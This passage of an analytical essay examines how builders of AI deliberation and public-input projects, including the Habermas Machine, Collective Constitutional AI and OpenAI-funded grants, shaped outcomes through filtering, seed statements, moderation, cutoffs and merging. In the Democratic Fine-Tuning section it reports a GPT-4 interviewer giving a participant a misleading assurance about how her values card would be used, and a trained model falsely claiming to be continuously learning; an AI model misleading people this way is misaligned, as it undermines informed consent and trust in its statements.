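They also compare the model's predictions to voting, and poor predictions to a confusing ballot paper. If the model predicts some people's votes less accurately than others', no voting rule can fully make up for that. They say those likely to lose out include people from under-represented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who write in non-standard English. People over 65 could also lose out, since the training sample had too few of them.

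### Sixty-four drafts, four to read

The machine runs four simulated elections with sixteen drafts in each, so it writes 64 drafts for every four that people read. For a group of five, the reward model must produce 320 scores while participants wait, which may be one reason for using a smaller model.

People could hardly sort the drafts themselves. The 2022 study allowed about a minute for each, so 64 drafts would take longer than a whole session on three questions. If the machine writes many drafts, it needs a filter, and a filter that models each participant separately is better than one that takes the first four drafts or lets an engineer choose.

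The filter still limits what the participants' vote can correct. If the reward model wrongly ranks a draft low for two people, the draft is eliminated and participants never get to rank it. Their rankings can reveal mistakes only among the four remaining drafts. Including one draft that has not gone through the simulated election would partly fix this, because participants could show whether they prefer it.

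The team's ablation experiments did something close to this by mixing statements from different versions of the machine. *habermas machine* describes a session from the supplement in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The full machine's statement won the first round. The second round's winner came from a version with the trained drafter but no simulated election. The statements in that round were all very similar, so this single session is only an illustration.

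The first winning statement in that session shows how much the drafter can contribute. It acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion. That proposal came from the machine, and none of the participants had suggested it. It may have been a good compromise, since the group chose it. It became part of the group's statement because the draft containing it won a predicted vote and then a real one.

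### What predicted endorsement leaves out

The pipeline searches for the statement that group members are most likely to rank highly. Any other merit counts only if it affects their rankings or quality ratings. *Lecture 8*, from an online course on training language models with human feedback, describes the general problem as optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what builders care about.

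The clearest omission is a check on truth. Suppose all five members of a group believe that the prison population is rising when it is falling. A draft that begins "As prison numbers keep rising" will probably please them more than one that corrects the mistake, and the machine never looks up the figure. Tessler and colleagues write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and gave priority to combining opinions fairly.

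Tessler and colleagues also state in the *Science* paper that the machine cannot check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it, and that ill-informed or harmful opinions may lead to ill-informed or harmful statements. They argue that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that citizens' assemblies rest on the idea that legitimate agreement can come from free and fair discussion. The comparison is limited, because assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate. The researchers accept this, and recommend using the machine only within a larger process that has its own safeguards.

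They count their vetted questions as one such safeguard. Participants in the 2022 study could press a button to report harmful content. Across 746 groups they pressed it nine times, and each time they said it was a mistake. This is reassuring about the vetted questions, but we can learn little from it about what would happen with the questions that the reviewers removed.

Adding information would require further design choices. The 2026 paper proposes an AI "expert on tap" that could draw on approved briefing material or search the web. Someone would have to approve the material or decide which search results to trust, and the paper warns that such help could unfairly silence minority views.

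The training rewarded good arguments to some extent, because participants usually gave reasons in their opinions and the quality rating asked about the argument. But rewarding endorsement can also favor vague drafts that leave out the reasons. If one person wants fewer people in prison because prison is cruel, and another because it is expensive, both could accept a statement that simply calls for fewer prisoners. A draft that calls prison cruel may lose the second person's endorsement, and one that dwells on the cost may lose the first's.

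The builders recognise a version of this risk. They found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but warned in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements with little content. A drafter can often mention everyone's main reason in a group of five but not in a group of a thousand, where every extra reason gives somebody something to dislike.

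The machine can record disagreement, but its training does not specifically reward it for doing so. In response to the charge that it manufactures agreement, Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement may reflect a range of opinions. A participant might endorse the statement as a form of "settled disagreement", reached through a fair process, without sharing every view in it. A sentence such as "most of us favour a lower voting age, but some worry about maturity" could therefore win broad approval.

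Such a statement could mean that, but the ratings can't confirm that participants meant it. The endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", which is poorly suited to finding out whether someone accepts the result of a fair procedure. Participants could have answered "agree" because they shared the majority's view or merely because they thought the summary was fair. The reward model learned from rankings by agreement, which mix these two reasons in the same way. To train a machine that aims at settled disagreement, the builders could have asked each participant two separate questions, whether the statement accurately described their own view and whether it fairly described the group's.

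In their 2026 paper, the builders describe common ground as a flexible goal. It can be a list of shared beliefs, or a statement of where the group agrees and disagrees, which could serve as the agenda for a later discussion. They describe the statements from the 2024 experiments as lists of shared beliefs.

### What the team published

DeepMind's team preregistered the sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses for all seven evaluation experiments, meaning it filed them publicly in advance. This makes it harder for researchers to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results. The preregistration covers the tests of the finished machine but not the choices made in building it, such as which questions to delete or which statements to train on.

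The team publicly released the code and the human feedback from training and evaluation. A third-party guide, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, lists files with participants' comparisons of drafts, their final preferences, their ratings of the positions under discussion and their answers to the survey after each round. An outsider could use these files to recount votes or to train a new reward model that ignores quality or gives more weight to older participants. They could not use them to learn how people would have ranked the drafts that the simulated election eliminated, because participants never saw those drafts.

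Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but did not see how it had predicted they would rank the drafts. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues proposed showing people these predictions during the discussion and letting them correct mistakes, or having the machine ask a clarifying question when a participant's view is unclear. Either change would give participants some of the control over predicted votes that only the builders now have.

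## Builders' records: how Collective Constitutional AI turned statements into principles

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants wrote most of the statements and people cast every vote. No model drafted statements or predicted votes. The builders influenced the result by choosing the participants and the seed statements, moderating submissions, and editing the winning statements into a list for training. Huang and colleagues printed the seed statements, a table of merged statements and both constitutions in the appendices to their 2024 paper, so readers can trace many sentences through the whole process.

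### Who could vote

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited the 1,002 participants. The team relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tools, so it could balance the sample by age, gender, income and region but not by race. It also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few participants spoke for everyone like them. Those are decent reasons, but as a result the team published no figures on whether, for example, older people liked the final list less than younger people did.

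Everyone first answered two multiple-choice questions about which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and which they had read news articles about in the past four months. The options included generative AI, the economy, TikTok, food and music. According to the appendix, the team invited only people who picked generative AI both times, although the main text loosely describes the requirement as having read about it "or" discussed it.

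The team added this filter because pilots without it attracted confused and spammy submissions, including one that began "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But the filter required people to have recently read about the technology and talked about it, which is a much stricter test than having heard of a product. It probably selected people with an unusual interest in AI, and balancing the sample by age and income would not correct for that. An attention check might have stopped the spam while keeping people who knew little about AI but could write a sensible sentence.

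The team also considered recruiting through social media advertisements, newspaper opinion pieces, its own contacts, or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. A national sample represented the US public better than any of these would have. But recruiting through such groups would have brought in more people with direct experience of biased software, who are few in a sample of 1,002.

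### Tracing the seeds

Readers can compare the organisers' 21 seed statements with the final list of 75 principles. Nine of the seeds are still recognisable there, and the organisers had adapted five of those nine from Anthropic's own constitution:

| Seed: the AI should... | Principle in the Public constitution | Adapted from Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| be as helpful to the user as possible | 31, merged with a similar statement | No |
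| not say racist or sexist things | 60, merged with two others | No |
| not be threatening or aggressive | 20 | Yes |
| not cause harm to the user or anyone else | 57, merged with one other | No |
| act in accordance with universal human equality | 65, merged with one other | Yes |
| respect the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | 40 | Yes |
| not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | 25 | Yes |
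| not act in a way that might threaten humanity | 24, merged with one other | Yes |
| not provide information unless very confident of it | 68 | No |

Principle 43 may be a tenth case. It mentions conspiracy theories, as one of the seed statements did, but its wording differs enough that a participant could have written the statement it came from.

As a group, the seed statements had no obvious advantage. Nine of the 21 (43%) reached the final list, which is close to the estimated rate for all statements. In the team's merging table, about 72 statements became 34 principles. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 113 of the 275 moderated statements (41%) reached the final list.

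Five of the seven seeds taken from Anthropic's list survived in recognisable form, compared with four of the other fourteen. This may have more to do with how mild they were than with where they came from. The team had labelled eight of the 21 seeds "potentially controversial", including statements about free speech, democracy, historical injustice and marginalised communities, and none of those eight survived in recognisable form.

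The survival of a seed statement doesn't prove that it had influence, because participants might have proposed the same idea without it. The merging table shows that they did so for five of the nine. One wrote "AI should not encourage racism", for example, and another wrote "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans". The table shows no close equivalent for the other four, but this is weak evidence that nobody thought of them, because the moderators deleted duplicates and may have deleted a participant's version as a copy of the seed. I would least expect people to volunteer the statement on torture and slavery when asked for chatbot rules.

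Seeds can also affect what people write. The team modified Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. At the start there were only the 21 seeds, so the first participants had to vote on every seed before writing their own statements.

The way Polis chooses the next statement also weakens the organisers' argument that mainly the earliest voters saw the seeds. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and worked out the selection formula from the source code. Between 2018 and early 2025, Polis gave new statements a large bonus, which shrank as votes came in, but it also favoured statements that people agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement had 121 times the weight of one with unanimous disagreement, if both separated the opinion groups equally well.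 Unless the team's modified version changed the formula, popular seeds would have kept appearing long after the first voters had gone. The extra votes would make a seed's score more precise, though not necessarily higher, and more people would see its wording before writing their own statements. Anyone could check this by counting how many of the released votes each seed received, and when.

Gelauff also found that seeds, the organisers' opening statements, usually do worse than participants' statements. Among statements with at least seven votes, 70% of seeds won a majority, against 84% of participants' statements. Organisers may write more provocative statements on purpose, as the Anthropic and CIP team did with eight of theirs. The team also wrote about as many seeds as the organisers in Gelauff's collection, who typically wrote 23.

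The seeds matter more for the claim that the public and Anthropic largely agree. Principle 20 of the Public constitution, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", is identical to principle 18 of Anthropic's list. The organisers turned Anthropic's principle into a statement, participants approved it, and the organisers turned it back into a principle. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* cites principle 40, on human rights, as an example of similarity between the lists, but that principle also began as a seed adapted from Anthropic's list.

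Participants voted for these statements and could have rejected them. Their effect on the overall comparison is also small. Huang and colleagues estimated a 50% overlap in concepts between the two lists. If that meant half of the 75 principles, leaving out the five borrowed ones would reduce the overlap to about 46%.

Principle 25 of the Public constitution, on torture and slavery, came from a seed based on Anthropic's list, and Anthropic had based its version on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Principle 40 has the same origin. Both principles should therefore be added to the exceptions given by Huang and colleagues, who wrote that the constitution appears to be largely "self-generated" and listed only one exception, inspired by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

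### What the moderators removed

CIP alone cut the 1,127 submissions to 275, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance, based on existing Polis guidelines. Its moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and statements too badly phrased to understand. They also removed statements that were irrelevant, asked for something technically infeasible, or concerned what the product could do rather than what values it should have.

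Deciding which statements are relevant takes much more judgement than removing nonsense, because it sets the agenda. One participant wrote "The AI should report illegal activity", and the moderators removed it because changing a constitution could not give the model a way to report anything. This was a sensible reason to keep the statement out of a training list, but the moderators also kept it out of the vote, so we can't learn from the experiment whether Americans want a chatbot to report its users. That question would probably have divided people more than whether a chatbot should be friendly. The technical reason was also temporary, since an assistant with access to email could report a crime.

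Another participant proposed barring people with criminal records from using the AI, and moderators removed that statement as well. In the announcement post, Huang and colleagues wrote that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

The moderators did not apply the feasibility rule consistently. The final list includes "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", although the chatbot could not learn from its conversations. The model Anthropic trained on the list later told a tester that it was continuously learning.

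The moderators rewrote statements when they could instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which keeps the meaning and makes it clear that the rule applies to the AI.

Huang and colleagues don't break down the 852 removed statements by reason, which makes it hard to judge how much power the moderators used. Moderation was mostly cleanup if 700 were duplicates or gibberish, but if several hundred were "irrelevant" or "infeasible", CIP decided a large part of what the public could vote on. Deleting duplicates also hides how many people independently thought of the same rule. On the standard version of Polis, Gelauff notes, participants never learn whether a moderator accepted or rejected their statement, so they have no obvious occasion to object.

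### Where the list stops

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, then took them from the top until it had 95 separate ideas from the public, to match the number it had counted in Anthropic's constitution. Two people independently split the statements into ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The last statement included scored about 0.723, compared with a median of 0.70 for all the statements.

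The length of Anthropic's list determined how much consensus a statement needed to become a public principle. If that list had contained 60 ideas, the threshold would have been higher and the public's list shorter. In the post, Huang and colleagues said that they kept every statement that "passed a threshold of consensus within both groups", which could suggest that they had decided in advance how much consensus a principle needs. In a December 2023 policy memo, they left out the threshold and said that the team "consolidated" the submissions into a constitution.

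The team matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's list because its training software had worked with that list, and it feared that a list of a very different length would cause problems. Equal length also makes the two lists easier to compare. But Anthropic had not settled on its own list, which *Claude's Constitution* describes as "neither finalized" nor likely to be the best possible. The team could also have matched the number of principles, 58, instead of the number of ideas. Or it could have kept every statement and made popular ones more likely to come up in training, which would have avoided a sharp cutoff between included and excluded statements.

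The sharp cutoff matters because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have about 139. The software put 708 people in one opinion group and 386 in the other, so about 90 of those votes would come from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A statement at the cutoff could have 85% agreement in both groups, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723.

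The standard error is the typical gap between a sample's result and the result if everyone had voted. For 85% agreement it is:

- √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90) = 0.038 in the larger group
- √(0.85 × 0.15 / 49) = 0.051 in the smaller group
- 0.85 × √(0.038² + 0.051²) = 0.054 for the product of the two

The true score of a statement at the cut-off could easily be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83. If the median score was 0.70, about 137 statements scored above it. About 113 statements were used for the final list, so up to two dozen fell between the median and the cut-off, all of them less than half a standard error short. With a new sample of the same size, many of these would probably have swapped places with statements just above the cut-off.

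Statements at the top of the list are much more certain to belong above the cut-off. A statement with 95% agreement in both groups scores 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.037, so it is almost five standard errors above the cut-off.

This calculation is rough. It treats the voters on each statement as a random sample of their group, but Polis chooses which statements to show people partly by how others have voted. Some of the 38,252 votes may have gone to statements that the moderators later removed. A statement near the line that received twice the average number of votes would have a standard error of 0.038 instead of 0.054. The published totals also don't quite match. The two groups add up to 1,094 people, not 1,002, probably because the group sizes date from before the team removed invalid participants. The 38,252 votes from 1,002 people average 38 each, but Huang and colleagues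 report an average of 34.

The number of groups is also less certain than it looks. Polis reports between two and five, so it can never put everyone in a single group. Gelauff recalculated the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes, without the running updates that Polis carries over from earlier in a conversation. He got a different number in 42 of them, and a higher one in 33 of those 42. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, but a third group could have changed the order of the statements around the cut-off.

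Huang and colleagues also measured how much people disagreed. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, which a statement would score if, for example, 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and 15% passed. They took this as a sign that people largely agree about how chatbots should behave, and suggested that public participation might "transcend partisan divides".

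The votes show broad agreement on these statements, but agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, which covers many subjects and countries, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. The moderators had also removed some of the more divisive proposals before the vote, and participants wrote many statements that hardly anyone would oppose, such as "AI should be respectful". The low index is therefore weak evidence that Americans would agree on harder questions about AI.

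### What fell below the line

Besides the proposal about the ordained minister, Huang and colleagues list three statements that failed because too few people agreed with them: that AI should not give advice, that it should have emotion, and that it should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

The appendix lists the two statements that divided the opinion groups, on the common good and individual liberty, as "conflicting public statements". The public voted on both, but the organisers had written them as seed statements and had chosen to set the issue up as a conflict.

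Other seed statements are missing from the final list without explanation, including one that the AI should support democracy and another that it should respect non-Western perspectives. Participants may have disliked these statements, but a statement can also miss the cut-off despite broad support. One with 84% agreement in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.714, which is too low.

### Merging

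Four people turned the winning statements into principles: Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of CIP, and Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt of Anthropic. Three people independently grouped similar statements and then agreed on a common version. Using several people reduces the risk that one editor's taste determines the result. But all of them worked for the organisations running the experiment, and no participant checked the merged text.

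Some merges worked well, such as the one that combined "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers" into a statement that includes both. But merging sometimes removed part of a participant's request. One participant had asked the AI to provide facts "and all possible solutions to questions". The editors combined this with two statements about accuracy, and the resulting principle covered only facts and accurate answers, leaving out the request for all possible solutions.

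Merging also meant that nobody voted on the combined principles, only on the separate statements behind them. People who agreed that the AI should not say racist things may have felt differently about the longer version, which also covers encouraging racism and discriminating by sexual preference. The difference in support is probably small in that case, but it could be larger for principle 45, which combines the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities.

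Readers can check most of the merges but not all. In the published table, the row for accepting different kinds of people mistakenly repeats two statements about asking for clarification, so the three statements that the editors combined into principle 55 are missing. The row on honesty refers to thirteen statements but prints only twelve.

The team merged statements so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. In the post, Huang and colleagues admit that keeping duplicates would in some ways have preserved majority opinion better, and that they aren't sure they made the right trade-off. Either choice is reasonable, because ten statements of one idea might mean that it matters to many people, or that Polis happened not to show the first version to the other nine writers.

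### From a ban to a comparison

Participants voted on what the AI should or should not do, and the editors then fitted each statement into the form "Choose the response that...". Some of the changes look like this:

| Statement that participants voted on | Instruction: choose the response that is... |
|---|---|
| "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" | "as helpful to the user as possible" |
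| "AI should be law-abiding" | "as law abiding as possible" |
| "AI should never control humans" | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "The AI should never sexually harass users" | "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |
| "The AI should never provide misinformation" | "least intended to provide misinformation" |
| "Ai should not lie" | "as truthful as possible" (the probable match) |

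The columnist Kevin Roose (2023), in *A Collective Constitution for AI (artificial intelligence)*, reported that people largely agreed with two more of the original statements, "The AI should not be dangerous/hateful" and "The AI should tell the truth". In the constitution, these became principles favoring the "least dangerous or hateful" response and the one "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible".

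The helpfulness statement kept its meaning after the change because it was already a matter of degree, but the bans lost some of theirs. Suppose a user asks about a medicine and both candidate answers give a wrong dose, but one also gets the side effects wrong. A rule against misinformation would reject both. The instruction that replaced it makes the judging model pick one, and training then rewards an answer with a wrong dose because the alternative was worse.

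This objection has limits, because repeatedly choosing the less misleading answer over thousands of comparisons should move the model in the direction the public wanted. Anthropic's own list also consists of comparisons, so the translation did not weaken the public's rules relative to Anthropic's. The team considered a template that would have quoted each public statement unchanged and asked which response was "most consistent" with it. That template would still have produced a comparison, and the team rejected it because it didn't resemble the style that had worked before.

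The editors had more freedom over the remaining words, and some of their choices changed the meaning. Taken literally, an instruction to pick the response "least intended" to misinform doesn't cover unintentional misinformation, such as the sincere-sounding mistakes language models often make, although the original statement clearly did. Similarly, participants voted on what the AI does, but the harassment principle is about how users would view a response.

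The editors did keep a ban in two principles. Principle 27 adds "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves", and principle 66 has a similar line about unlawful acts. So the format allowed absolute language, at least as an addition, and the editors could have used it for lying or misinformation too.

*C3AI* (2025), a later framework for writing and testing constitutions, began with 495 possible principles from five sources. Its researchers dropped the Public constitution because the original team had modified the participants' statements, and instead used the released statements that people had most agreed or disagreed with. They still had to reword these as instructions, which suggests that translation is hard to avoid. They also found that positively worded principles matched human preferences better than negative ones, so changing "should not lie" to "as truthful as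 possible" may have helped the training even though it altered the rule. *C3AI* did not rerun the experiment's votes with a different cut-off or test other ways of merging statements.

### How much weight each idea received

Bai and colleagues' method draws principles from the constitution at random. Huang and colleagues say they did not weight the statements differently, but list weighting the draw by consensus as an alternative. If every principle was equally likely to be drawn, each of the 75 in the public constitution had a 1.3% chance in each draw, and each of the 58 in Anthropic's had a 1.7% chance. In that case, the more principles a constitution has on a subject, the more often training uses one of them.

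The table counts principles by subject. Some principles fit more than one row, and another reader might count a few of them differently.

| Subject | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, honesty or misinformation | 11 (15%) | 5 (9%) |
| Danger to humanity as a whole | 1 (1%) | 3 (5%) |
| AI holding power over people or putting itself first | 2 (3%) | 8 (14%) |
| Objectivity or impartiality | 4 (5%) | 0 |
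| People with disabilities | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Offence to people outside the rich West | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | 0 | 3 (5%) |

Editing partly explains why the public seems to care more than Anthropic about truth and less about catastrophe. The team merged repeated ideas in the public's list but left Anthropic's as it was, with the word "harmless" in six principles. Anthropic's three principles on danger to humanity are to choose the response that is less of a threat to humanity, the one that is less "existentially risky", and the one that is less risky in the long run. The team would probably have merged these three into one under the rules it applied to the public's statements.

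Merging also affected the public's ideas unevenly. Three of the participants' winning statements were about people with disabilities, and the editors merged them into one principle. Without merging, those three would have been 2.7% of about 113 statements, twice the share they got in the final principles. The share about truthfulness barely changed, from 16% of the statements (about 18 of 113, by a similar count) to 15% of the final principles. The editors kept several near-repeats about truthfulness, such as a response that is "as truthful as possible" and one that is "close to the truth". They also kept separate principles on "hatred or bigotry" and on "hate speech or harmful ideologies".

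Other differences between the lists are harder to attribute to editing. Anthropic's list has nothing on objectivity or disability, while participants wrote ten of the winning statements on objectivity and bias alone. The organisers also put statements about professional advice and non-Western perspectives to the vote, but none reached the public's final list. These omissions reflect participants' votes on ideas that Anthropic had included, though we can't tell whether the statements failed badly or narrowly.

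Principles that are equally likely to be drawn during training can still have unequal influence. Huang and colleagues trained both models on the same set of prompts, which they said was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

The list also doesn't settle what to do when principles conflict. Principle 72 favours the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", and principle 35 favours the least toxic one. The two would conflict if a user asked for an insulting joke. Participants voted on each statement separately, and the team left such trade-offs to the model.

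## Builders' records: the projects OpenAI funded

Anthropic and CIP ran one procedure and trained a model on its result. OpenAI paid ten outside teams to try different procedures, without promising to use any of the results. The teams made most of the detailed choices, but OpenAI had already set the subject, the timetable and the kind of method it would fund.

### What OpenAI settled first

In its call for applications, OpenAI listed eight policy questions, and teams could add their own. The eight included how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes, whether it should offer emotional support, and whom an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO". OpenAI limited the grants to how models behave because it could then change a model as participants recommended and compare the versions. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also deal with economic impact or the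 distribution of AI's benefits.

Within that limit, the questions were fairly open. OpenAI asked under what conditions, "if any", assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice, so someone who wanted a ban could say so without rejecting the question.

OpenAI reviewed applications on eight factors, including how a team would protect minority opinions, keep out moderators' biases and work at a large scale. It preferred online methods to face-to-face ones, accepting that this would lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. It expected each team to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October 2023, fourteen weeks after the planned date for choosing the winners. These terms favoured quick online tools. A citizens' assembly would have had trouble meeting them on a grant of $100,000, because an assembly can take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands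 or even millions of dollars, according to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023).

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries and that far more than ten teams were qualified. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked ten with varied backgrounds and approaches. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of one project's paper, did most of his work on it while he was a researcher at OpenAI.

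OpenAI had told applicants that the projects' results would not bind it, at least for now, and that developing better methods mattered more than the answers the projects produced. In January 2024 it announced a new team to build a system for incorporating public input into its models. The grant teams would help with pilots, but the plan gave neither them nor their participants a vote on what OpenAI adopted.

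### Collective Dialogues: GPT-4 drafts and facilitators choose

Konya works for Remesh, whose online platform the Collective Dialogues project used. His team ran its process three times with Americans, and each run took roughly $10,000 and two weeks. In the first of three dialogues, people learned about a topic, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software estimated the missing votes.

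The team then ranked the answers, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked ones into policy clauses. The facilitators chose some of these for a first draft, and experts revised it. People in a second dialogue commented on the draft, and those in a third voted on the final version.

| Topic | People recruited for the three dialogues | Support for the final policy | Lowest support in any demographic group |
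|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250, 250 and 1,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 300, 300 and 1,000 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 300, 300 and 1,000 | 78% | 72% |

The team ranked each answer by its level of agreement in the demographic group that agreed with it least, an egalitarian function applied to groups instead of individuals. The researchers chose the groups in advance, by age, gender, religion, race and political party, whereas Polis derives its groups from the votes.

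The results for medical advice show how much the choice of groups matters. Among people who felt more excited than concerned about AI, 87% supported the policy, compared with 54% of those who felt more concerned than excited. If the researchers had also grouped people by their attitude to AI, the lowest support they reported for any group would have been 54% instead of 70%. About a quarter of the sample felt more concerned, which was more than the 100 people the team required per group. Hispanic participants made up 7% of the sample, compared with 19% of the population, which was too few for the team to treat them as a separate group.

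Konya and colleagues also found that their sample was unusually optimistic about AI. In a national Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI, twice the share in the sample used for the medical policy. Reweighting the sample to match Pew's figures lowers support for that policy from 75% to about 66%. The researchers put the possible overestimate at up to ten points. They warn that this correction assumes nothing else about the sample needs adjusting. Still, recruitment could clearly affect the result about as much as the choice of topic did.

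The vaccine results show why someone still had to choose between popular answers. The team asked 273 people how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when experts disagree. An estimated 55% agreed that the AI should mention the disagreement and link to current information. The same share agreed that it should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals, so at least a tenth must have agreed with both. In the published breakdown by age, religion and sex, the lowest agreement in any group was 48% for linking and 51% for avoiding the topic, so the team's own rule would rank avoiding the topic higher if applied to those groups alone. The final policy has the AI give information and suggest seeing a doctor.

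GPT-4 wrote the clauses from the top-ranked answers and a summary of them, following the style of two sample clauses from the researchers. Each clause was scored on how well an answer supported it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the AI should link to reputable medical sources. The closest answer had 60% agreement in its least favourable group, and GPT-4 gave a rating of 0.8 for how far that answer implied the clause, so the clause scored 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

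The facilitators typically received 30 to 40 clauses and kept 7 to 15, discarding at least half. They looked for clauses that were diverse, coherent and well supported, criteria that left much to their judgment. Konya and colleagues list this among the process's limitations and say that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage its legitimacy. Giving the same clauses to a second set of facilitators would be an inexpensive way to measure how much the selection depends on who makes it.

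The researchers found the experts through their own contacts. Doctors who read the draft on medical advice pointed out that it relied on "trusted sources" without specifying which ones, so the team added a ranking, from medical societies' guidelines at the top to individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. In the final vote, 64% supported that clause, the second-lowest support among the policy's eleven clauses. The lowest was 63%, for a clause under which the AI would share scientific information but give no diagnosis or treatment advice.

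Both clauses stayed in the policy. Participants could show that they disliked a clause, but the final vote measured support for a finished policy, and the researchers describe no minimum level of support that a clause had to reach.

The order of the questions also affected the result. The researchers asked people whether they supported a policy before and after they rated its clauses one by one, and support was higher the second time in every case. Konya and colleagues see this as a sign of deliberation. People may have understood the policy better, or they may have felt that they ought to approve the whole after approving most of its parts.

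### Democratic Fine-Tuning: a chatbot looks for values

Collective Dialogues let people answer the questions however they liked, but the Democratic Fine-Tuning team accepted only answers that fitted its definition of a value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that matter to people for more than practical reasons. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with a close friend, you need one that is open and may want one that feels intimate, but only the intimacy counts as a value. They also exclude "pro-choice", which they class as a rule, and "abortion is murder", which they class as an ideological slogan.

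The researchers recruited 500 Americans, and each chose one of three hypothetical requests to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking about a son who won't do his homework, or a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or asked for a story from the participant's life. It then wrote an editable "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card.

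Before showing people the card it had written for them, the software checked whether an earlier card meant the same thing. If one did, it showed them that card instead and asked how well it fitted. This reduced the number of cards to 85. Afterwards, 95% of participants said that the shared version represented them well.

One published interview shows what the cards can leave out. The participant first answered that the girl shouldn't have the abortion because it would be murder. GPT-4 eventually produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their religion would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She objected again, received a similar assurance, and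 agreed on the same condition.

The printed card doesn't mention her condition. The assurance was also misleading, since the project was collecting values to guide a model that everyone would use. Other participants later favoured a milder value, under which ChatGPT would consider the person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a strength, because it makes the result harder to sway with slogans. But the participant had started with a clear view about what the girl should do, and the format provided no way to record it.

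The team linked the cards in a "moral graph". An arrow from one value to another means that most people who considered the pair thought the second was wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. To collect these judgements, the team had GPT-4 write stories about people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

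In one story, someone who believes in discipline talks to a friend about astronomy, spends hours reading about it and decides that curiosity works better. The researchers designed the prompts to make each change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, so each story supported change in only one direction. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could find out by showing half the participants the opposite story, about someone who drifts from hobby to hobby until a strict routine helps them finish something.

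The team picked the winning values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. The team compared PageRank with a count of direct votes, using as a test case "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As the team included more people's judgements, this value rose under PageRank and fell slightly under direct voting.

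Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that PageRank can bring out relevant experience without anyone naming experts beforehand. Their comparison of PageRank with another rule is good evidence that PageRank changed the order of the values, since both rules used the same participants' judgements. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because it covers only one value, which came up in 22% of 60 interviews.

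Participants liked the process, and 89.1% felt well represented. For comparison, the team ran two Polis votes with 300 other people each, and those participants gave lower ratings. The high ratings may partly reflect how pleasant it is to be asked about your life for fifteen minutes, regardless of how the answers are used.

A second figure, 89%, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In the appendix, it is the share of people with a losing value who endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a much stronger claim. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would like the model's behaviour as much as they liked the interview.

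### Generative Social Choice: one kind of model writes and predicts

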